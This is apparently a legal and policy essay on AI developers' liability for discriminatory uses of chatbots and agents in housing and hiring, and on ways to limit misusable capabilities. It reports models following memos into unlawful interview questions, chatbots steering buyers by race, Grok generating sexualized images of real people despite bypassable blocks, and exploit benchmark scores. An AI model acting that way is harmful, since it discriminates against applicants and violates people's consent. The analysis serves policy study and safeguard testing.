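
The second request is the difficult one. In *Bouck*, the case about scam ads, Section 230 did not protect Meta from claims over false statements that its AI had allegedly written. An AI company could reply that a scam ad is illegal because of the false statement itself, while a housing ad is illegal because it states a preference, which here came from the landlord. The reply has some force, but the housing ad is illegal because of what it tells readers, and the model determined that content. A court that followed *Bouck* would probably let the case go forward.

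Even if Section 230 does not protect the company, the plaintiff still needs a law the company broke. The natural choice is the Fair Housing Act's ban on discriminatory ads, which covers anyone who "makes" one and requires no motive. A human copywriter who drafted the same line would find it hard to deny making the ad. The company can answer that a draft in a private chat harms nobody until the landlord posts it.

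This claim also gets harder to bring the better the model does what the landlord asked. An ad breaks the law only if an ordinary reader would take it to express a preference. The landlord wanted an ad that puts families off, and a capable model can write one by dwelling on the steep stairs, the thin walls and the neighbors who work nights. An ordinary reader would not see a preference in that ad.

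A plaintiff could instead claim that the company aided the landlord. Every AI company knows that some users ask for unlawful things, and in California that general knowledge is not enough to support the claim. But *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* reports that in *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg thought Meta might have acquired specific knowledge before it reviewed the finished ads, when a scammer asked the tool for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and unbelievable returns.

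The landlord's request is plainer than the scammer's because "put families off" states the aim, while someone has to notice that the scammer's promised returns are absurd. If other judges agree with Seeborg, a company could acquire specific knowledge every time its model processes such a request, even if no employee reads it. Appeals judges may well refuse to go that far, since the Supreme Court described aiding in *Taamneh* as conscious and culpable participation, which is hard to find in a server that handles a billion requests. Under the rule in *Cox*, the company would win unless it had encouraged landlords to make such requests.

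Section 230 is therefore a poor defense for the maker of an ordinary chatbot, but the discrimination claims against the maker are not strong either. A plaintiff's best case is an ad that openly states a discriminatory preference in words the model supplied.

### Warnings and care in *Walters v. OpenAI*

A Georgia court has decided a case about a chatbot maker's liability for what its chatbot wrote. The case concerned defamation, but the company relied on its warnings to users and the care it had taken, as any AI company would want to. The judge ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, unlike the judges in the Facebook cases.

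Mark Walters hosts nationally syndicated radio programs about gun rights. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a group both men had ties to. ChatGPT falsely replied that Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl was suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was made up, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

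On May 19, 2025, the court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as fact. It also held that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, either through negligence or through the "actual malice" that a public figure has to prove. Finally, it held that he had not shown damages, since he conceded in his deposition that he suffered none.

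The judge decided the first ground on the basis of OpenAI's warnings. Riehl had seen repeated notices that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he knew that the lawsuit was more recent than ChatGPT's information. On the second ground, the deciding factor was the care OpenAI had taken. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) recounts an expert's testimony for OpenAI that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters offered no evidence against that, but argued that releasing a chatbot known to make things up was negligent in itself. The judge answered that such a rule would make any company operating a model liable for every mistake, "no matter the care it took".

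*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, cautions against reading much into the decision because the case was so weak. It also notes a problem with measuring care by industry practice. OpenAI is big enough to set the standard it then meets, while a smaller company may lack the resources to meet it.

Warnings would protect an AI company much less in a discrimination case. They protected OpenAI because a reader who doubts a false statement has not been misled. A family that never gets an apartment is worse off whether or not anybody believed the chatbot. A notice that the model "can make mistakes" is also irrelevant to the landlord, who got what she wanted.

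A company's care to prevent discrimination should help it against a negligence claim. It is also useful evidence against an aiding claim, since a company that trains its model to refuse discriminatory requests plainly doesn't want them to succeed. Cox's warnings to its subscribers helped it in much the same way. But a plaintiff who relies on an open exclusion, an unjustified unequal effect or the ban on discriminatory ads does not have to prove carelessness. The Georgia judge's worry about strict liability might make other judges reluctant to stretch those laws to AI companies, but it doesn't justify ignoring the text.

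Chang draws a different lesson from the case. Riehl remained the one who decided because he chose the prompt, read the answer and judged it. The same is true of a landlord who reads a draft ad and posts it, but not of one who lets an agent act for her.

### The agent that drops parents

Suppose the landlord has 30 applications, eight of them from parents. One applicant lists two children on the form, and another mentions her daughter's school in a cover letter. The agent rejects all eight by email and ranks the other 22 for the landlord to consider.

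If the AI company runs the agent on its own servers, this use resembles *Liapes* more than the ad does. The company's software worked out who was a parent, used that fact to turn people away, and sent the rejections. An applicant could sue the company directly under the Fair Housing Act, as she could sue a rental agent who followed the same orders. Section 230 hardly fits, because her complaint is about the rejection, not anything the company published. Of the landlord's uses, only the ready-made option exposes the company to more liability.

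The company would argue that the landlord committed the act, using a service that everyone gets on the same terms, and that its usage rules forbid discrimination. It would also say that a typed instruction, unlike Facebook's gender setting, is hard to detect and block. This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because the agent had to process the instruction correctly to drop the parents, so the company has software that can recognize such instructions.

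When an employer gives an AI agent the same sort of order, a rejected applicant suing the AI company under federal law would usually have to show that the company was the employer's legal agent. Under Judge Lin's test in the Workday case, an employer who types "drop everyone over 50" has set the criterion, and the software only applies it. If the employer types "pick the ten best", the software supplies the standard, as Workday's allegedly did. The AI company could therefore escape the federal claim when the order is openly illegal but face it when the order is innocent. State laws against aiding discrimination would cover part of that gap.

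It also matters who runs the model. Suppose the landlord downloads a published model and sets up the agent on her own computer. Chang argues that the publisher cannot be her agent, because it has no arrangement to act for her. The publisher also can't see or refuse her instruction. Its relationship to her is about as distant as Sony's was to the owner of a video recorder.

### Do models go along with unlawful requests?

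All of this assumes that the model does as the landlord says. Researchers do not seem to have tested that for housing, but *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested something similar for hiring. It gave 18 models a bank of 200 interview questions and told each to pick 25 for a job candidate. The bank had 150 lawful questions and 50 drawn from federal statutes, regulations and EEOC guidance on what employers may not ask, such as "Are you pregnant?" and "What are your childcare arrangements?" Nine lawyers reviewed the bank and agreed with 86.7% of the unlawful labels. Where they disagreed, it was often over whether a question breaks the law by itself or is only evidence of an intent to discriminate.

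When the models had only a description of the job, no model took more than 6.6% of its questions from the unlawful set. The researchers then added memos from the employer. One presented an internal policy listing areas that interviewers had to assess. Another said that the company's insurer required candidates to have no pre-existing medical conditions. Nobody told the models to break the law, and several broke it much more often. Under the policy memo, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from no unlawful questions to 63.4%, or about 16 of the 25. Picking at random would have given about six. (The researchers had switched off that model's step-by-step reasoning for the main test, so it may do better in normal use.)

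The models differed widely. Under the insurance memo, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose 41.7% of its questions from the unlawful set, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 chose 0.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed its choices under any memo. Nghiem and colleagues also gave the task to human resources professionals, 41 with only the job duties and 36 with the policy memo. The professionals chose 1.2% of their questions from the unlawful set without the memo and 11.6% with it, so an official-looking policy can sway people too, but nine of the 18 models did worse than the professionals.

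A short instruction to comply with employment law, naming the main statutes, cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's unlawful share from 36.9% to 1.2%, averaged over the four kinds of memo. Among the professionals given the policy memo, it cut the unlawful share from 11.6% to 1.9%. Adding the text of the laws made almost no further difference, which suggests that the models already had the legal knowledge and needed only the instruction.

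These results would help some AI companies in court and hurt others. The court in *Walters* compared OpenAI's care with that of the rest of its industry. A company whose model picked unlawful questions most of the time would struggle to argue that it could not have done better if a rival's model almost never did so and one paragraph of instructions would have fixed the problem. The study shows only what the models do in general, so it would not prove that a company knew of any particular employer's misuse.

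HireWatch measures one narrow task with fixed choices, and choosing an unlawful question is quite different from rejecting a person. The landlord's order to exclude parents is also much blunter than a memo from an insurer. Models may refuse it more often because it is so blunt, or because makers train them on such cases, but the experiment doesn't test either explanation.

### A screening product built by another firm

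In the fourth use, the landlord buys a tenant-screening program from a firm that built it on someone else's model. That firm is the obvious defendant. Renters sued SafeRent Solutions, alleging that its automated scores disproportionately kept Black and Hispanic applicants out of apartments, especially those who pay with federal housing vouchers. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that the case settled and that the renters relied on the unequal effect by race because federal law does not protect people by source of income. In Evanston, Illinois, the group Open Communities settled a similar suit over AI that systematically rejected renters with housing assistance, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2024).

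The model's maker is one step further removed from the landlord than the screening firm is. If the firm told the model to lower the score of every household with children, the firm chose the category and sold the result to landlords. The maker supplied a component on the same terms as to everybody else, much as the gun manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson* sold through distributors. It rarely knows what any one customer has built, so a claim that it aided the landlord would usually fail for lack of knowledge. A claim that it was the landlord's agent would have to rely on two contracts, neither of which gives it the job of choosing tenants. The maker's exposure would grow if it advertised the model for tenant screening, or if it kept supplying the firm after someone showed it that a particular product discriminated.

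The maker is at greater risk of liability if nobody gave an unlawful instruction and the model itself treats applicants unequally. Most experiments on this kind of bias involve resumes. Gao, Jiang and Yan, in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), had 13 models judge matched pairs of male and female candidates. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the others favored women, by 0.18 to 5.8 points, and two showed no gap. The models that favored women also tended to favor minority candidates. The researchers think this may come from the training that makers use to improve models' behavior.

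After *Ames*, a man who lost a job this way would face the same standard of proof as a woman. He might argue that the maker had trained its model to prefer women. The maker would reply that it was trying to remove a bias and overcorrected, which under *Feeney* is different from acting because of the harm to men.

Much of the evidence points to real but small gaps. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,909 decisions from four models on hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the person's name to suggest one of six combinations of race and sex. In hiring, names suggesting a white man scored lowest wherever a consistent pattern appeared. The effect was between a sixth and a third of the typical difference between a model's scores when it answers the same question twice.

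Morla and colleagues also explain how such gaps get overstated. Even if the names make no difference, the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two scores. An earlier draft of their paper compared a six-group spread with the difference between two runs, found a ratio of about 2.4 and called it a substantial disparity, though nearly all of that ratio came from comparing six scores with two. Anyone who sues based on an audit like this should expect the defendant's expert to check for this first.

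The gaps also depend on how somebody sets up the model. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that models choosing between equally qualified candidates picked women more often than men. For software engineering jobs, they favored white applicants over Black ones when they were allowed to choose neither, but not when they had to pick one. The firm that builds the product decides whether the model can choose neither. A renter suing over unequal effects has to identify the practice that caused them, and the model's maker could argue with some justification that the cause was its customer's design.

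Checking approval rates may miss unequal treatment. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had AI models judge 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied. The models judged each application twice with identical finances, once with the home in a mostly minority neighborhood and once with it in a similar but mostly white one. When a model denied both versions, it gave more reasons, and different ones, for the minority neighborhood. This happened even with a model that showed almost no gap in its decisions. A tenant-screening program that did the same could give a landlord a longer list of faults for some applicants than for others with the same record.

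### When the chatbot answers the renter

Home seekers can also ask a chatbot directly, with no landlord involved. For *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026), Samad, Lam and colleagues, mostly researchers at the National Fair Housing Alliance, asked seven models to recommend zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. The prompts described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or did not mention race. In all four cities, when the prompts gave no other information, some models directed Black and white buyers toward zip codes where their own group was the majority. Some did the same with Hispanic buyers in every city but Houston. Adding what the buyer wanted, such as a short commute or a safe area, usually increased the number of models that did this. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dated from 2024 and early 2025, and their makers have since replaced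 them.

Real estate agents who do this are steering, which the Fair Housing Act forbids. This puts a chatbot's maker in a worse position than any of the landlord's requests except the ready-made option. The company cannot blame a user, because no user chose to discriminate, and Section 230 offers it little protection, because its own model wrote the recommendation. The company would argue that it isn't a broker, and that a suggestion doesn't make any home unavailable to a buyer who can search every listing in the city. It could add that the buyer volunteered her race, but an agent whose client did the same would still have to ignore it.

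Proof would also be easier than it was for Rosemarie Vargas, who could not see the ads that Facebook had hidden from her. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question twice, changing only the race, and compare the answers. A single pair of answers proves very little because models vary from one run to the next, but a fair housing group could ask the question a thousand times in an afternoon.

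## How should AI developers limit capabilities that users can misuse?

Courts may take years to settle who is liable for what a model does, but a developer has to decide now how its model will respond to a landlord who wants to keep children out of her building. The developer can leave out a feature, refuse a request, check who is asking, or watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. All of these stop some misuse, but most also hinder people with lawful reasons to do much the same thing.

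### Who should bear the duty?

One argument for putting the duty on providers is that a provider can fix a problem for all its users. In the HireWatch experiment, one paragraph about employment law almost entirely stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from choosing unlawful interview questions. Google could add such a paragraph for every employer. Otherwise thousands of employers would each have to think of it, and those most likely to break the law are probably the least likely to add it.

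The provider also has evidence that nobody else has. When the landlord's AI agent rejects a mother's application, she sees only a polite message that looks like any other rejection. The provider has a record of the landlord's instruction, the eight parents the agent rejected, and perhaps forty other landlords who gave similar instructions.

The provider does profit from the misuse, as people often point out, but this is a weaker argument than the other two. An electricity company also profits from illegal casinos, and nobody expects it to look for them.

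ICLE, which supported Facebook's appeal in the Liapes case, made the opposing argument in economic terms. It argued that the duty should fall on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest overall cost. That cost includes the lawful uses people lose when a provider cuts back its service for fear of liability. ICLE accepted that the provider is sometimes the right party, for example when it can monitor its users cheaply or when nobody can find the users who did the harm. But it argued that Facebook was not the right party because it cannot know its advertisers' motives. ICLE concluded that Facebook could comply only by removing, for everyone, any setting that might lead to liability.

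But Facebook had already found another way when it restricted the settings only in ads for housing, jobs and credit. This required knowing what an ad was for, not the advertiser's motive. ICLE's test is sensible, but it seems to favor Liapes when applied to a gender setting on a form that insurers fill in.

ICLE's point about limited knowledge is much stronger when legality depends on a fact that only the user knows. A building for people aged 55 and over may lawfully refuse children, and its manager would type the same order as our landlord. The AI company doesn't know which kind of building the order is for.

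The user is also responsible. The landlord is breaking the law on purpose, and if only software makers were held responsible, users might come to assume that whatever a tool allows is legal.

It therefore seems reasonable to divide the duty according to what each party knows. The provider should deal with any misuse it can recognize from the feature or the request, such as a filter for parents on a rental form. The user should be responsible for facts that only she knows, though the provider can ask about them when a false answer would do serious harm. Even Eric Goldman, a critic of the rulings against Facebook, wrote in his 2021 blog post *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Discriminatory Housing Ads* that anyone launching a self-service ad tool should anticipate discriminatory uses.

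### Lawful uses that a limit should spare

Plenty of people have good reasons to use a protected trait. Before adopting a limit, a developer can check what it would do to users like these:

- A clinic wants to tell gay men about free HIV tests, and a drug company wants to reach older people with an ad for a medicine that mostly they need.
- A shop sells wedding dresses and would rather not pay to show them to men.
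- A mosque wants to tell Muslims nearby when its services are.
- A bank's compliance officer wants to know whether the bank's software rejects more Black applicants than white ones with similar finances.
- A tenant pastes in an ad that says "no kids" and asks whether it is legal. A fair housing trainer asks for ten discriminatory ads to use in a class.

A filter that blocks any request mentioning race, sex or children would fail nearly all of these people. It would also miss many landlords who want to discriminate, because they can ask for "quiet professionals" instead.

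When developers limit capabilities, compliance officers are the most important users to consider, because they can't find discrimination without data on race. Meta had to estimate users' race before it could correct its housing ads. A model trained to avoid the subject of race entirely would be useless to the people who check models like it for discrimination.

### Changing what the product offers

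The bluntest limit is to leave the option out of the product. This prevents its misuse and keeps the company out of the position in which it is most exposed to liability, but it also takes the option away from lawful users. Suppose 100,000 advertisers use a filter that hides ads from parents. Of these, 2,000 are landlords, and 50 of those landlords run buildings for people over 55. Assume that everyone except the other 1,950 landlords uses the filter lawfully. Removing the filter altogether stops those 1,950 but takes it away from 98,050 lawful users. Removing it only from rental ads stops the same 1,950 and takes it away from only 50 lawful users.

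Users of an ad platform can get around a missing targeting option by choosing another that selects nearly the same people, as researchers did on Facebook with interests such as BlackNews.com. This is easier with a chatbot, because a landlord can type what she wants. Leaving out a menu of options removes a suggestion and a shortcut, but the model can still do the task.

Restricting an option only in housing, jobs and credit, as Facebook did, burdens lawful users much less than restricting it everywhere. But it fails when the list leaves out a field that needs the restriction, as Facebook's left out insurance, or when the software misidentifies the field. Identifying the field is harder for an AI company because users don't choose "housing" from a menu before talking to a chatbot. A capable model will nearly always recognize a rental application, but it may have to guess when a user gives it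 a spreadsheet without headings.

Changing the defaults and the advice takes very little effort. An agent that ranks people can ignore age, religion and whether they have children unless someone tells it otherwise. The company can also review its help pages and, without harming anyone, add a one-line warning to landlords and employers beside advice like Facebook's on excluding men.

Defaults work on people who aren't trying to discriminate. In HireWatch, a short reminder of the law worked on the human resources professionals too. A reminder won't stop the landlord, who already knows she is discriminating. It may also disappear when another firm builds a product on the model, because that firm writes its own instructions.

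### Refusals and terms of use

A model can refuse improper requests. Developers can evidently train models to do this, since some models in HireWatch resisted the employers' memos and others did not. But users can get around a refusal by not saying what they want. The landlord can ask for an ad that dwells on the steep stairs, or split the job into steps that each look harmless.

Refusals also block fair housing trainers and compliance officers, whose requests contain the same words as those of a landlord who wants to discriminate. A landlord who gets a flat refusal mostly learns to rephrase the request.

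A model will often do better to complete the lawful part of a task and say what it left out. If a landlord asks it to rank 30 rental applications and mark down families with children, it could rank them all by income and rental history and tell her that it ignored children because federal law generally forbids landlords to reject families. If her building is exempt because it is reserved for people 55 and older, she can say so. Either way, she gets a usable ranking and can't later claim that she wasn't told about the law.

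The large developers also set written rules for their customers. In late 2025, OpenAI's rules forbade automating high-stakes decisions without human review in fields including housing, employment, credit and insurance. Google had a similar rule for automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights. Anthropic required its customers to have a qualified person review decisions about hiring or eligibility for housing, and to disclose that they were using AI. It also expressly barred people from using its models to promote discriminatory practices.

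Requiring human review is a sensible precaution against software mistakes, but it doesn't stop the landlord from discriminating, because she is the reviewer. A recruiter could also meet the requirement on paper by approving every rating without reading it.

Terms of use place little burden on lawful users, and in some places, such as Colorado, they can affect a provider's legal position. But users can ignore them unless the company enforces them, and there is little public evidence that AI developers have enforced their rules against discrimination. A rare public example of enforcement involved a different harm. In July 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a man who had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. One lawsuit might deter other users, but a company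 could hardly sue everyone who breaks its rules.

### Checking users, monitoring them and testing results

Some companies ask users to prove who they are or what they intend to do. The Justice Department alleged that Facebook's 2017 plan to have housing advertisers certify their compliance did not keep out exclusionary ads. A dishonest user can certify falsely with one click. Checking that a building is for people over 55 would take documents, an employee to read them and perhaps a few days. That delay is reasonable before letting an advertiser exclude children, but few users would wait that long for help wording an ad.

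Identity checks deter people who are afraid of being traced. They do less to deter a landlord who thinks she is entitled to choose her tenants or that nobody will look. They also turn away some people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a tenant asking whether her landlord has broken the law.

Monitoring can reveal patterns that no single request shows, for example that a landlord has used a series of innocent-sounding rules over a year and rejected every family that applied. But when misuse is rare, most of the requests an automatic monitor flags will be lawful. Suppose one request in 1,000 asks for unlawful discrimination, and the monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it will flag 95 of the 100 unlawful ones and 999 lawful ones, so about nine in ten of its flags will be mistakes.

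The same monitor's flags are far more often correct if it screens only requests to choose among tenants that also mention children. Suppose one in five of these requests is unlawful. Out of 1,000, the monitor will catch 190 unlawful requests and wrongly flag 8 lawful ones. An employee could review all 198 and close accounts where necessary. When the monitor screens a broader set of requests, the company should do no more automatically than ask the user a question.

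Users can escape monitoring by spreading their requests over several accounts. Monitoring also reduces everyone's privacy and gives the company knowledge that a plaintiff may later use against it.

Testing outcomes catches discrimination that nobody asked for, including discrimination through substitutes for race or sex. On Meta's platform, correcting outcomes reduced racial skew more than removing options did. AI companies seldom learn the outcomes, because landlords don't tell them who moved in. They can instead test a model before release and after every update by giving it pairs of applications that differ in only one trait. This finds discrimination that comes from the model itself but not discrimination that comes from a landlord's instructions, and it covers only the traits the company tests.

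### Grok's image editor

xAI, which also runs the social network X and is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, added limits to Grok's image editor one after another in early 2026. The harm was sexual, not discriminatory, but people could see from outside what most of the limits did.

X had built the editor into the social network in late 2025, according to Virginia's complaint in a later lawsuit. A user could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Requests surged after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualized images of women.

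The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children and estimated that about 65% of the images were sexualized. Its random sample of 20,000 images contained 101 sexualized images of children, which suggests more than 23,000 such images in total.

On January 8, X limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers. According to TechSpot (2026), the idea seems to have been that people would not misuse the tool if X had their names and card details. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still make them, and anyone could still use the separate Grok app without paying. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, quoted critics who called the change "insulting" and "not effective". The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI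 companies over Grok's image generation*, explains that a paywall changes who can request an edit, but the software must still determine which edits to make.

On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. It also blocked users from generating such images where they are illegal (Kapoor 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Musk wrote the same day that, with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow some nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. Limiting nudity to imaginary adults was a much better restriction because it kept a lawful use and ruled out the harmful one.

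X did not apply its block on Grok well. TechSpot mentioned reports that the block was easy to bypass. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The block also did not cover Grok's own app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

X might have done better to base its limits on consent. An image editor can't detect whether the woman in a photo has agreed to the edit, but it can treat her as not having agreed when the photo comes from somebody else's post. A swimwear shop could still upload pictures of its own models and declare that they had agreed. Reuters found that Grok made images even after some users told it that the people in the photos had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

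None of these measures removed the images Grok had already made. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the campaign group's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's URL could still view it. In June, an investigation found that Grok was still hosting sexualized fakes of famous women, as IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

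Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), welcomed the January block but continued the formal investigation it had opened on January 12. By October it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties. On November 23, Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue over the images. According to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026), they allege that the company promoted Grok's "spicy mode" without proper guardrails and misled people about its safety.

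Both states argue under consumer protection law that the company's assurances about its safeguards were false. A developer that advertises a limit should therefore make sure it works. Oregon also argues that offering the tool with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. The company replied that it prohibits explicit images of real people made without their consent, and that users deliberately got around its protections. No court has ruled on either suit.

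The company's reply is less persuasive because the misuse was predictable. People had been making sexual fakes of real women for years, and one forum hosted 43,000 such videos at its peak in 2023. X could have tested the January 14 block for workarounds before it put the editor one click away from everybody's photos.

### Moonshot and the models that people download

X could at least change Grok whenever it liked. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Most limits then stop working:

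| Limit | Stops a careless user? | Stops a determined user? | Survives a download? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not building the option | Yes | Partly, because she looks for a substitute | No, because others can build it |
| Restricting it by field | Yes | Partly, if the software recognizes the field | No |
| Defaults and advice | Often | No | Only as advice |
| Refusing requests | Yes | Partly | Until somebody retrains the model |
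| Terms of use | Sometimes | Only if the company enforces them | On paper |
| Identity or purpose checks | Sometimes | Partly | No |
| Monitoring | Yes, if someone acts on it | Partly | No |
| Testing outcomes | Yes | No | Yes, for flaws fixed before release |
| Removing the ability in training | Yes | Partly | Mostly, though others can train it back in |

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, publishes the weights of its models. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it tried to make the model worse at hacking by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

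*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it this skill. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the tasks that the model practiced for reward. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

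To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version that had kept the security material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. For each flaw, the model got the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version with the material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, the released model on 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, on 33.3%.

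The new training had raised the score by 57 points, and removing the material lowered it by fewer than 10, about a sixth of the gain. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. That might frustrate an attacker who has to break one particular program, but it would make little difference to one who can choose among targets or try a fourth and fifth time.

The effect was small, probably because hacking relies on skills that programmers need anyway. A model that can find a memory error to fix it can also find one to exploit it, and Moonshot wanted to keep the ability to fix such errors because its customers want it. To lower the hacking score to K3's level, the company might have had to give up much of what made the new model worth releasing.

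Moonshot defends releasing K3.1 Pro by arguing that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. It also says that the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so the release does not extend what attackers can do. By its own count, DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. These arguments have some merit, but makers of closed models can monitor use and close accounts, and a limit based on what competitors have released will rise whenever they release something stronger.

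AI models' hacking ability has been rising quickly. In July, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly behind the most recent leading models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3's successor was released three months later.

Removing the ability would work even worse against discrimination, because picking out the parents in a stack of applications takes only ordinary reading comprehension, and no one would want a model without it. Deleting a model's knowledge of discrimination law would probably backfire, because the models in HireWatch seemed to rely on that knowledge once reminded to comply. Outcome tests before release are more promising for models that people will download, although they can't stop a user who gives an unlawful order.

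### A procedure, applied to one feature

Suppose an AI company is about to add a shortlisting feature to its assistant. The user uploads a folder of documents and says what she is looking for, and the assistant returns the ten best with reasons. People will use it for contractors' bids, essay prizes, job applications and prospective tenants. The company could prepare for the launch as follows:

1. **List the uses to protect and the misuses to expect.** The first list should include a senior housing manager and an auditor who uploads old applications with the applicants' race marked on them. The second should include the landlord who wants no children and an employer who wants nobody over 50.

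2. **Work out what the assistant can recognize.** It can tell a rental application from a plumber's bid, so the company can set special rules for homes, jobs, loans and insurance. It can't tell whether a building is for people over 55, so it will have to ask.

3. **Take out what has no good use in those fields.** The page should not suggest "Find me quiet couples" as an example, and the filters on offer for a folder of rental applications should not include age or children. The prize committee can keep its age filter, since some prizes are for writers under 30.

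4. **Set the default and the response to an improper order.** When it ranks people for a home or a job, the assistant ignores protected traits and says so. If the landlord tells it to drop parents, it ranks everyone and explains why. If she says that she runs senior housing, the company asks for proof before it switches the exclusion on. The auditor's request goes through, because she wants rates by race and not a shortlist.

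5. **Test for bias and for needless refusals.** The company takes 1,000 rental applications, adds a seven-year-old to a copy of each and has the assistant compare the two versions, switching which comes first. If the child makes no difference, the childless version should win about 500 times, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about 32. If it wins 560 times, the launch waits. The company also runs a few hundred lawful requests from the first list and counts how many the assistant wrongly refuses, because otherwise it could pass the bias test by refusing everything.

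6. **Try to get around the limits.** Employees should spend a few days playing the landlord. They can rename the columns, split the task in two, or ask for tenants "without school runs", and they should repeat each trick in the phone app and in the version sold to other businesses. X's block on Grok's account would have looked much weaker after an afternoon of this.

7. **Make the sales pages and the terms match.** If the company doesn't want to take on the duties that come with tenant screening, its terms should rule that use out, its website should not show a smiling landlord, and the assistant should decline the task. If it does want landlords as customers, it should claim only the safeguards that passed the tests.

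8. **Decide in advance what to watch and when to act.** The company reviews flagged requests only in the four sensitive fields, warns a user the first time and closes the account if she persists. It repeats the paired test with every new version of the model. It also names the employee who can switch the feature off for rental applications if a version fails.

The landlord can still cross the parents off the ranked list herself. She would do this outside the assistant, so the company can't prevent it, and a rejected family would have to hold the landlord responsible.
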